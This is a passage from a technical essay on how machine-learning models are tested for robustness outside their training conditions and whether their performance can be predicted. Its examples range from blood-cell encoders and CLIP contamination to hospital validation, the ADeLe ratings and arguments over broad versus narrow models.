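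Because the strength rises in steps, testers can record each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which the model gets it wrong. In snow, failures built up gradually. In the cartoon style they bunched around one middling strength, possibly because the models began to answer "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet category. Rankings changed with strength as well. A standard vision transformer beat the other designs on slightly painterly images and fell behind them on strongly painterly ones, so a test at a single strength would have picked a winner more or less by accident. (A failure point also presumes that a model gives the same answer every time. AI agents often don't, and testers have to run each task repeatedly.)

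A good score on a graded test shows how much of one specified change a model can tolerate, but not that it would tolerate the same change in real conditions. When Dünkel and colleagues trained a classifier on real photographs, it did better on their generated weather than on real photographs of bad weather. They attribute this to other differences in the real photographs, such as size and image quality. They may well be right, but a car's vision system has to handle those differences too. The generator also reproduces patterns from its own training data, so a failure in "snow" may be due to something else that the generator tends to draw with snow.

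Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to synthetic image changes predicts robustness to natural shifts. Among nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to images altered by an attacker. Individual corruptions were better predictors than the average of all of them, but none predicted robustness to every natural shift, so a developer who wants to know how a model handles real snow still needs photographs of it.

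### Blood cells and a ceiling

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tried to apply effective robustness to 15 encoders for images of white blood cells. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. They froze each encoder's parameters, trained a small classifier on its output using images from one laboratory collection, and tested the pair on three other collections made with different equipment. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for five cell types.

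| Encoder | Home collection | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L (blood cells) | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| RedDino (blood cells) | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B (general images) | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| CLIP-B/16 (general images) | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |

DinoBloom-L had the best home score of the 15 encoders but ranked tenth on MLL23. Effective robustness didn't help compare the encoders, because their home scores all lie between 0.980 and 0.997. With so little spread, the slope of the fitted line depends on differences of a few thousandths. Whatever the slope, the line predicts much the same shifted score for every encoder, so subtracting that prediction leaves the ranking as it was. Sharma and Tapadiva recommend comparing the home and shifted rankings directly. On MLL23, the correlation between them was 0.27.

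The measure therefore needs models that differ in ordinary accuracy, as ImageNet classifiers did in 2020. Many current models score near the maximum on tests built for older ones, so their accuracy on those tests varies too little for the measure to work well.

Synthetic tests would have missed the failure too. Artificial changes to the stain's colours barely affected the DinoBloom encoders, yet on MLL23 two of them recognised fewer than a quarter of the lymphocytes, a common type of white blood cell, and mostly labelled them as neutrophils.

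### When the test was in the training data

Every design so far assumes that the test conditions are new to the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the leave-one-domain-out test requires an unseen test domain but doesn't mention pretraining. A developer can hold back all the sketches in PACS and still start from a network pretrained on millions of sketches from the web.

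CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match images with captions. It did far better than ImageNet-trained models on drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects, and researchers often took that as evidence that it could generalise to new styles. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by removing renditions from the training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of these to train classifiers to sort the rest of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They set the classifiers strictly enough that about 98% of the images assigned to a category belonged there. This gave them LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

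They then trained CLIP networks from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed misplaced images.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

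Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect a similar loss with larger training sets, but they had too few sorted images to check. On natural shifts such as ImageNetV2, the network trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as one trained on the full mixture, but it had far less on renditions.

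Removing near-copies of the test images from the training data doesn't ensure that a test measures performance on new styles. In an earlier experiment, CLIP still did well after everything that closely resembled a test image was removed, which seemed to show that it could handle unfamiliar styles. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions of other things. If a model has been trained on a million sketches of dogs and houses, a sketch of a violin doesn't test it on a new style.

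The result also suggests a possible reason why some of the 2020 classifiers trained on extra data had up to 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a test made up of renditions, but only a point or two on ImageNetV2. The extra data may have included renditions, although nobody sorted those datasets to check.

CLIP is still just as good at recognising drawings, so its scope includes them and someone who needs a model for drawings can use it. But the test no longer supports the claim that CLIP would do equally well on a style missing from the web.

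Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, applied a similar idea to DomainBed. They scored each test image by how closely a pretrained CLIP-type network's representation of the image matched its representation of the correct label written as text (for example, "a photo of a dog"). They discarded images with very low scores, because many were mislabelled, and those with very high scores, because the label often appeared as writing in the picture. They split the rest at a score of 0.21 into aligned and poorly aligned images, then fine-tuned the network with various methods and tested it on both groups. The figures are averages over five image collections.

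| Method | Aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood had the best score on the full DomainBed benchmark, but on poorly aligned images it did no better than a combination of two older methods. Plain ERM did worse than not fine-tuning the network at all. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on what the network learned in pretraining and gain little from the new training data.

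Some of the fall from 84.7% to 57.1% occurs because poorly aligned images are harder to classify in general, often because the object is small. Even the network that had trained on the test domain scored 15 points lower on them than on aligned images. A fairer measure is the gap to that network, which is 6.3 points on aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Much of this gap comes from TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife camera images. Without it, the gaps shrink to 0.4 and 7.6 points, so the gap is still larger on poorly aligned images. Alignment measures how well the network had learned an image's content, not whether its pretraining data included similar images. Teterwak and colleagues found that similarity to the pretraining images was a much weaker predictor of success.

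Sharma and Tapadiva tested exposure more directly. They fine-tuned a small general-purpose encoder, which had no blood-cell training, on labelled cells from Matek, then trained a new classifier on the home collection as before. The score on Matek rose from 0.497 to 0.778. On MLL23, which came from a scanner the encoder had not been trained on, it rose from 0.614 to 0.761. The encoder had evidently learned something about cells in general, but the gain on the familiar scanner was larger by 0.133. When they repeated the experiment with each of the three outside collections in turn, the familiar collection's average advantage ranged from 0.059 to 0.128. Someone who saw only the final Matek score would therefore have overestimated the model's robustness.

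This fine-tuning used labels, which pretraining usually doesn't, so the effect may not be the same size in pretraining. Pretraining on a collection also doesn't guarantee good performance on it. DinoBloom's pretraining included all three outside collections, but DinoBloom-L still did poorly on MLL23.

### One outside hospital, or every hospital

In medicine, researchers usually test a model outside its training conditions through external validation, which means running the finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. If the model passes, they often say it generalises. Critics regard this general claim as a myth. They favour recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards.

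Arithmetic supports the critics on the word "generalises". Suppose a model would fail at 95% of all hospitals. It would pass at a randomly chosen hospital one time in twenty, so a single pass can't rule out this failure rate at 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, ten passes in a row rule out a failure rate above 26%, and ruling out one above 5% takes about sixty. These figures assume that hospitals are chosen at random, but those that volunteer for a study are unlikely to be a random sample.

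The conclusion can also depend on which outside site is chosen. A paper that tested the Mount Sinai pneumonia model only in Indiana, and not at the NIH, could have reported success. Of the blood-cell encoders, DinoBloom-L would have looked better in a test on Matek alone, and RedDino in a test on MLL23 alone.

A local test measures performance in the environment the hospital cares about, and it can also lead to a fix. The blood-cell classifiers were badly overconfident on the new collection, where the average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.35, compared with 0.004 on the home collection. Adjusting the confidence with labelled cells from the home collection reduced the gap only to 0.32, while using labelled cells from the new collection reduced it to 0.07. Sharma and Tapadiva therefore advise laboratories to recalibrate for each scanner and site. By the same reasoning,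 a pass loses its value when the hospital replaces its scanner or the supplier updates the model, which is a reason to repeat the test.

Many hospitals have too few cases for reliable local validation. The Indiana data, for example, include only 39 pneumonias. If a model catches 80% of pneumonias, a test with that many has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. At the NIH's rate of 1.2%, finding even 39 takes about 3,250 X-rays. Cutting the margin to 5 points takes about 246 pneumonias, or 20,500 X-rays, all with reliable labels, which a small clinic can't collect every quarter. Researchers have ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases, but these need assumptions of their own. A local test also can't help much before a hospital has access to the model, and if every hospital tests privately, the next one learns nothing from the results.

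External validation is therefore worth keeping as a filter. A failure at an outside hospital disproves the claim that the model works everywhere, and often exposes a shortcut that the developer can fix. A success justifies a trial at the next hospital, which should use its own data to decide whether to adopt the model. If cases are scarce, several similar hospitals could pool their results, though they would have to show that they are similar.

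### Testing a technique

Some techniques, such as interpretation methods that try to explain why a model produced an output, are applied to many models. Such a technique has to work across different models and tasks as well as environments, so testing it on one model and one dataset covers only a single case, however many explanations it produces.

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose TRUST, a framework that grades interpretation methods on five tiers of evidence. The fourth tier is scope transferability, which is whether a method works beyond the dataset and context it was developed in. To meet it, researchers should try the method on at least dozens of varied tasks, as they have long done with predictive models, and use the results to state where it applies and where it doesn't. They should also run it on simulated or simplified data for which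 they know the right explanation. This last step matters more for interpretation methods than for classifiers, because a wrong explanation can sound plausible indefinitely, whereas a wrong diagnosis eventually comes to light.

Sanchez and Yu graded four methods and rated all of them only "partial" on this tier. Iterative random forests, which look for combinations of factors that act together, came with three biological studies, ranging from fruit-fly embryos to human heart disease, and with simulations in which the true combinations were known. Sanchez and Yu still want more datasets and fields. SPEX, which finds interacting words in a language model's input, needs no access to the model's internals, so in principle it runs on almost any model. But its developers had tried it on only a handful of datasets, and being able to run it on a model doesn't show that its answers there are right.

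Yu helped to develop all four methods, which makes the modest grades more believable, but a sample from one research group can't show how the field as a whole would score. The grades also depend on judgement, because "dozens" is the only number in the tier and the framework has no rule for how different two tasks must be to count separately.

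## Can performance be predicted where no test has been run?

A reliable local test of the pneumonia model could take more than 20,000 labelled X-rays, and nobody can test a language model on every request it will get. Researchers therefore try to predict performance from evidence that is easier to get, such as a model's results on other tasks, unlabelled data from the new environment, or the model's internal workings. These predictions can be good, but they all depend on assumptions about how the new conditions resemble the old ones.

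### Rating what a task demands

A benchmark score of 80% is little help in predicting performance on a new task, because it doesn't show what the questions required. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADeLe, a method that rates tasks and language models on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The last two are atypicality (how unusual the task is) and volume (how long a competent person would need).

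Each scale has a rubric that describes levels 0 to 5. Each step up means, roughly, that a tester would need ten times as many people to be at least 95% sure that one of them would succeed. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists the tasks, which include law-school entrance questions, chemical reactions, medical calculations and competition mathematics. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong.

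Suppose a question describes a patient with failing kidneys and asks which of four doses of a drug is safe. GPT-4o might rate it 4 for knowledge of applied sciences (which include medicine), 3 for quantitative reasoning and 1 on the other 16 scales. Because the question has four options, its unguessability is 75%.

The next step is to find the model's ability on each scale. There are too many combinations of levels to test them all, since 18 scales with six levels each make about 100 trillion. Zhou and colleagues take one scale at a time and, at each level, keep only the questions that have no higher rating on any other scale. The kidney question therefore counts towards applied knowledge at level 4 but not towards quantitative reasoning, because a model might fail it for lack of medical knowledge.

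Suppose a model answers 88% of the applied-science questions correctly at level 1, 73% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 27% at level 4. A curve fitted to these points, much like an agent characteristic curve, crosses 50% at level 3, so the model's ability in applied science is 3. Doing the same for every scale gives the model's ability profile. Suppose its ability is 4 in quantitative reasoning and 5 on every other scale except applied science.

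A simple formula compares the profile with the question:

S = ((σ(a₁ − d₁)^r + … + σ(a₁₈ − d₁₈)^r + g^r) / 19)^(1/r), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In this formula, a is the model's ability on a scale, d is the question's demand, and g is the chance of guessing correctly. The formula uses the same generalised mean that Fourati applied to GPT-5's scores. For the kidney question, σ is 0.27 for applied knowledge, 0.73 for quantitative reasoning and 0.98 on each of the other scales, while g is 0.25. With r = 0.25, the best of the three values Zhou and colleagues tried, the predicted chance of success is 86%.

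That is far too high, because the model got only 27% of the level-4 questions in applied science right. The 16 scales on which the question is easy outweigh the one on which it is hard. If the question needed only level-1 medical knowledge, the prediction would rise to just 90%. The formula ranks the two questions correctly, but its probabilities aren't believable. In the real data, its AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.757, and its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

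Zhou and colleagues make their main predictions with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They train a separate forest for each of the 15 language models, using the questions' 19 ratings and the model's right and wrong answers. A forest can learn that a single unmet demand is enough to make an answer wrong. The forests don't use the ability profile, so the profile is mainly useful for explaining a model's results.

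Those explanations can settle some arguments about whether AI can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second is much more demanding. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that researchers who disagreed were often talking about different levels of difficulty.

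### How good the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues tested the forests on new questions from tasks in the training data, and on tasks and whole benchmarks left out of it. The table gives AUCs averaged over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| What the forest uses | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Six of the ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
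| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom's taxonomy and overall difficulty | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |

ADeLe beat every alternative, including Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. But its lead over asking GPT-4o to rate a question's difficulty from 1 to 5 shrank from 0.109 on new questions to 0.048 on new benchmarks. New benchmarks are the closest of the three to a truly unfamiliar use.

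The forests' probabilities stayed more reliable. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, was 0.024 on new tasks and 0.038 on new benchmarks. When a forest predicts a 70% chance of success, a user can therefore expect the model to succeed roughly 70% of the time.

Calibration was also ADeLe's main advantage over a language model trained to predict the same successes directly from the questions. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of ADeLe's co-authors about an earlier version of the work, reports that outside the training distribution the forest had a calibration error of 0.022, compared with 0.075 for a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B. The forest's AUC was only slightly higher.

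Microsoft reports that ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably an AUC, since the forest's AUC for GPT-4o was 0.881, though that was measured on new questions from familiar tasks. If the figure is instead the share of correct predictions, it needs a baseline for comparison. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time.

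### Raters, scales and newer models

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the models under test, which could distort the results if it underrates questions that it wrongly judges it can answer. Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings with those of a panel of people and found high agreement (0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect). When they repeated the analysis with ratings from another model, DeepSeek-V3, the average AUC on new questions fell only from 0.838 to 0.835, and the AUC for GPT-4o itself fell from 0.881 to 0.876, so GPT-4o's double role seems to have mattered little. A much smaller rater, LLaMA-3.1-8B, agreed less with the panel, and its ratings gave somewhat worse predictions.

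The choice of scales is harder to defend. Six ratings predict success on new benchmarks almost as well as 19, which suggests that many of the scales add little. Zhou and colleagues reply that the most useful scales differ between families of models, so six that suit today's models may not suit the next ones. They keep all 18 partly because more detail makes failures easier to explain. But some scales have little evidence to support them. Among questions whose highest demand is spatial reasoning, models did not fail more often as the rating rose, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the small number of such questions in the benchmarks.

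Part of the forests' success also comes from how people write tests. Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone gave an AUC of 0.742 on new questions, largely because a model may have memorised common questions or can guess on multiple-choice tests, whereas people asking an assistant for help rarely give it options to choose from.

All 15 models were released by early 2025. The strongest, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and current models would leave far fewer failures to learn from. The rubrics would need higher levels, because they group together everything at level 5 and above. Predictions for o1 also got much worse on new benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, their AUC fell from 0.844 on new questions to 0.673, the second-lowest figure of the 15, while the AUC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.876 to 0.802.

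ADeLe also predicts performance on single answers, and its developers have left for later work planning and other abilities that agents need. Long tasks magnify small errors in a prediction. If an agent must get 50 independent steps right, a 99% success rate per step gives it a 61% chance of finishing, and a 98% rate gives it 36%. An error of one percentage point, which hardly matters for a single answer, can therefore change whether the agent is more likely to succeed or fail. Real steps aren't independent, since an agent's early choices determine what it has to do later.

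### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

A hospital considering a new model usually has plenty of X-rays, but few with reliable labels. Several methods are designed to estimate the model's accuracy from the X-rays alone.

One method uses the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the labelled cases at its home hospital, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of all the labelled cases. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 75% of cases at a new hospital, the method predicts an accuracy of 75% there. This works if a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy at both hospitals.

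Another method measures how far the distribution of the model's predicted labels at the new site is from the distribution of true labels at the original site. A large distance suggests that the model is performing poorly at the new site. But when prevalence differs as much as it did between Mount Sinai and the NIH, even a perfect model would appear to perform poorly.

A third method compares the predictions of several models. When two models disagree about a case, at least one is wrong, so more disagreement usually means lower accuracy. But models that share a shortcut can agree on a wrong answer.

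In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 test datasets. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted performance and by actual accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows one method of each kind on seven datasets.

| Dataset and change | Confidence | Label distance | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
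|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial noise, blur and so on) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| TerraIncognita (new wildlife cameras) | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from new hospitals) | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.39 | −0.83 | 0.16 | 0 |
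| CheXpert (worst-served group of X-ray patients) | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods worked well on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had mostly used to test them, but much less reliably on natural shifts. Some of the correlations were strongly negative. On CheXpert, a hospital that chose a model by its label-distance score would probably have ended up with one of the worst-performing models.

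Shortcuts explain many of these failures. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so models learn to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Label distance also fails because everyone in the test group is blond, so a model that labelled them all correctly would produce a very different mix of labels from the training data, where most people aren't blond. To check the role of shortcuts, Yu, Li and colleagues also tested groups that had no such association, using one category of object at a time from PACS. The five methods they tried had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 on these groups.

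The results for NICO++ suggest that these methods can work when the relation between image and label is fairly stable. The dataset's backgrounds vary a great deal, but that relation changes less than in comparable datasets. The size of a visible change is therefore a poor guide to whether a performance prediction will be right.

A hospital can't tell from a ranking of models, even a perfect one, whether the best model is good enough. If the true accuracies of three models are 60%, 65% and 70%, predictions of 80%, 85% and 90% rank them perfectly, but each prediction is 20 percentage points too high.

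A developer may instead want to rank environments for a single model, to find out where it will do worst. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tried this with offensive tweets from 15 American cities and Amazon reviews of 15 kinds of product. A second model learned to predict the first one's mistakes, and they ranked the cities or kinds of product by the number of mistakes it predicted. Language models produced better rankings than measures of how much the text had changed.

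The ranking was unreliable when the environments had similar accuracies or when the error predictor missed the kinds of mistakes the first model made. The first problem is partly unavoidable, because even a labelled test with 1,000 tweets per city would often put two cities with accuracies of 80% and 81% in the wrong order. But the order hardly matters when the difference is that small. The second problem is more dangerous, because the error predictor may then rate the model's worst city as one of its best.

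### Looking inside the model

Confidence is only a model's output, and a model can be confident for bad reasons. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead checked whether a model was solving a problem in the way that had worked before.

In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model is told an item's price and must decide whether it lies between two limits. A sound method is to compare the price with each limit and then combine the results. Earlier research had found where a language model represents these intermediate results. Huang and colleagues copy that part of the model's internal state from a new question into other questions that the model is known to answer correctly. If the answers to those questions change as the copied result implies they should, the model probably computed that result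 correctly, and the researchers predict that its answer to the new question is right.

They then changed the currency from dollars to lira, which shouldn't affect the answer. A standard probe learns to recognise correct answers from the model's internal state without regard to what each part does. Its AUC fell from 0.955 to 0.627, while the copying method's fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. Over five tasks, each changed in two ways, the copying method was the best predictor in eight of the ten tests, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

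The method needs access to the model's internals, several extra runs per question and, above all, prior knowledge of how the model solves the task. Researchers have that knowledge for a price comparison, but for a general knowledge exam that mixes law with algebra, they know little more than how the model handles multiple choice. On the unchanged exam questions, the copying method did slightly worse than plain confidence. Most experiments used one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the changes left the underlying task the same.

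Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, use even less information. They use only a model's parameters, without running it on any data, to predict how much accuracy it will lose under a shift. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches some directions more than others. The amounts of stretching are the matrix's singular values, which together make up its spectrum. One statistic, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. It is 1.02 for singular values of 10, 1 and 1, because one direction dominates, and 3 for singular values of 5, 5 and 5.

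Bae and colleagues calculated such statistics for 116 foundation models of text, images, proteins and other data. No single statistic worked well for all the models, but the correlations rose when the researchers grouped similar models and chose the best statistic for each group.

| How they grouped the models | Average strength of correlation with the loss |
|---|---|
| All 116 together | 0.245 |
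| By training strategy | 0.478 |
| By architecture | 0.745 |
| By both | 0.824 |

The same statistic can correlate with loss in opposite directions for different kinds of models. Average stable rank correlated positively with loss (0.81) among 10 BERT-type text models, but negatively (−0.89) among 11 protein models with a similar architecture and training method.

The 0.824 figure is probably too high. The 15 groups contain only 5 to 16 models each, and the final choice of statistic depended on the data. If someone tried seven unrelated statistics on five models and accepted a correlation in either direction, the chance that at least one would reach 0.8 by luck would be about 63%. The seven statistics Bae and colleagues used are related, and theory guided the choice, so the risk is lower but not negligible. The number of parameters, which anyone can look up, did at least as well as the chosen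 statistic in six of the 15 groups.

They also correctly predicted the direction of the result for three more families of models before testing them. The prediction for one family, 11 models that read brain recordings, is meaningful evidence. The other two predictions each compared only two models, so a random guess would have had an even chance of being right each time.

A statistic based only on a model's parameters has the same value wherever someone uses the model. It might help a hospital choose between two models, but it can't show which of two hospitals a given model would suit.

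### Two worlds with the same inputs

Without labels, no method can detect concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. School grades run from 1 to 6 in both Switzerland and Germany, but the best grade is 6 in Switzerland and 1 in Germany. Suppose a developer trains a model on Swiss records to identify pupils who need extra help, and a new school sends four grade averages without saying which scale it uses.

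| Average grade | Model's answer | Truth if 6 is best | Truth if 1 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | needs help | needs help | doing well |
| 2.0 | needs help | needs help | doing well |
| 5.0 | doing well | doing well | needs help |
| 5.5 | doing well | doing well | needs help |

The model is right about every pupil in one world and wrong about every pupil in the other. The grades have the same distribution in both worlds, and only their meaning, P(y|x), differs. The model's confidence, parameters and internal state are therefore the same in both, and other models trained on Swiss records would agree with it equally often. ADeLe's ratings wouldn't distinguish the two worlds either, because they depend on the question and not on the answer key.

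Any method that uses only this information must give the same estimate in both worlds. If it predicts 90% accuracy, it is 10 points off in the first world and 90 points off in the second. Predicting 50% limits the error to 50 points in either world, but the school learns nothing from it. More unlabelled records wouldn't help, because a million grade averages could fit both worlds just as well as four do.

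The school could resolve this by stating which scale it uses or by labelling one pupil. Real changes are usually less extreme and take more labels to detect. If a new hospital labels 10% of cases by a different rule and the images don't reveal which ones, a random sample of 29 labelled cases has a 95% chance of including at least one of those cases. Measuring how much they reduce the model's accuracy would take many more labelled cases.

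## What are the reasons for preferring a wider or a narrower scope?

Nobody can test a method everywhere people might use it, and predictions of its performance depend on assumptions that may fail. Developers and buyers therefore also rely on general arguments about whether to prefer a broad method or a narrow one. Much of the disagreement over these arguments arises because some are about training algorithms and others are about trained models.

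### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for breadth comes from the history of AI. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of research and argues that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. His argument has two premises:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available.
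2. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows, whereas human knowledge that researchers build into a system helps at first and later holds back progress.

Researchers who build in what they know about a subject eventually lose to those who rely on search and learning. Chess programs that searched many moves ahead beat programs built on human ideas about chess, and the same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat methods that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks with much less built in now do better.

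The chess example is less clear than Sutton suggests. The scientist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second but also judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of them from chess experts. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn, if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. This feature was critical in one of the games against Kasparov. Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid of computation and expert knowledge.

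"General" in Sutton's essay must describe the way of building systems rather than the scope of the finished system, since Deep Blue also played only chess. AlphaZero, a later program from the AI company DeepMind, fits the lesson better. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without hand-made features, and its successor MuZero added 57 Atari video games. But MuZero needed separate training for each game, a point that StationLM's summary of a podcast attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. One algorithm with a wide scope therefore produced dozens of models with narrow scopes. The Bitter Lesson gives a reason to prefer the broad algorithm, but no reason to want one trained model that plays all 60 games.

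Sutton doubts that large language models are as great a success for the lesson as they might seem. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he says that they use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace them. Patel replies that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, as when models learn to solve olympiad mathematics. Sutton answers that mathematics is a special case because its consequences can be computed, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

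Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, adds that a chess program can generate any number of games, but a language model can't make up the facts it needs. In her view, a model can't avoid depending on human knowledge when that knowledge is much of what it has to represent. If so, the lesson applies most strongly where a computer can easily check its own attempts, as in games and formal proofs, and less strongly in medicine, where far fewer such checks are available.

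### What the lesson means for a fixed budget

Sutton concedes that if the available computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. A hospital that has a fixed budget and needs a system next year is in roughly that position. Sutton says that general methods win "ultimately", and Nielsen objects that this could mean in 5 years or in 100. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

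Suppose a hospital is choosing between a hand-built program with a fixed error rate of 10% and a general learning algorithm with an error rate of 40%. The algorithm's error rate halves with every tenfold increase in computation, so it needs 100 times as much computation to match the program. That takes about 13 years if the same money buys twice as much computation every two years, but two years if it buys ten times as much every year. To choose, the hospital needs a deadline and an estimate of how fast the price of computation will fall.

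Someone with a small budget can also benefit from computation that others have paid for. *h1* (2026) describes a system that proves theorems by running a language model in a simple loop. The loop succeeded 82.5% of the time and cost $121, compared with 76% and $317 for a more elaborate system called APN. *h1* attributes such results to newer models, which improve the system without any change to the loop. In rare cases, repeated attempts did not close the gap to other systems. Since both systems prove theorems, the comparison is evidence for building in less structure, but it is little help in deciding whether to cover more subjects.

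Built-in knowledge is still valuable where people can state it exactly. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but become solvable when researchers build in the symmetries of the physical laws. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agrees, and suggests that the Bitter Lesson applies more to fields where knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics.

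### Sharing the cost of development

A developer can spread the cost of a broad model over many uses. In an invented example, a general model costs €10 million to develop and €200,000 to adapt to each use, while a specialised model costs €700,000 per use. The general model saves €500,000 each time, so the developer breaks even at

10,000,000 ÷ (700,000 − 200,000) = 20 uses.

A hospital that buys access to the general model doesn't pay the €10 million itself, so it may save money even if it has only one use for the model, depending on the price.

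A wider scope also saves people labour. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* against universal designs for forecasting, but accept that such a design makes an attractive baseline because people can apply it to new data with little manual work.

This argument leaves out the costs of running the model and of its errors. Suppose each use involves 8 million cases over its lifetime, and the general model costs 5 cents more per case to run. That adds €400,000 per use, which cuts the saving to €100,000 and raises the break-even point to 100 uses. If the general model also makes one extra error per thousand cases, and each error costs €50, that adds another €400,000. The general model then costs €300,000 more per use than a specialised one, and no number of uses will recover the original €10 million.

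Adapting a model may also cost more than its users notice. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes a tool at the bank Morgan Stanley that gives financial advisers a summary, a draft email and updated client records about 40 seconds after a meeting. To run it, the bank maintains data pipelines that satisfy regulators, procedures for managing the model's risks, and an oversight group. Another bank could share the cost of the same language model, but would have to pay for its own pipelines, procedures and oversight to make it safe to use.

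### Learning related tasks together

If several tasks have something in common, a model that learns them together has more evidence about the common part than a model that learns only one. Dhar and colleagues put this in mathematical terms. With m training cases for a single task, the gap between a model's error on those cases and its true error is at most proportional to

√((C + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where C measures how flexible the class of models is and δ is the chance that the limit fails. As in their estimate of average performance, n tasks with m cases each count as nm cases, so pooling 25 tasks would make the limit five times tighter.

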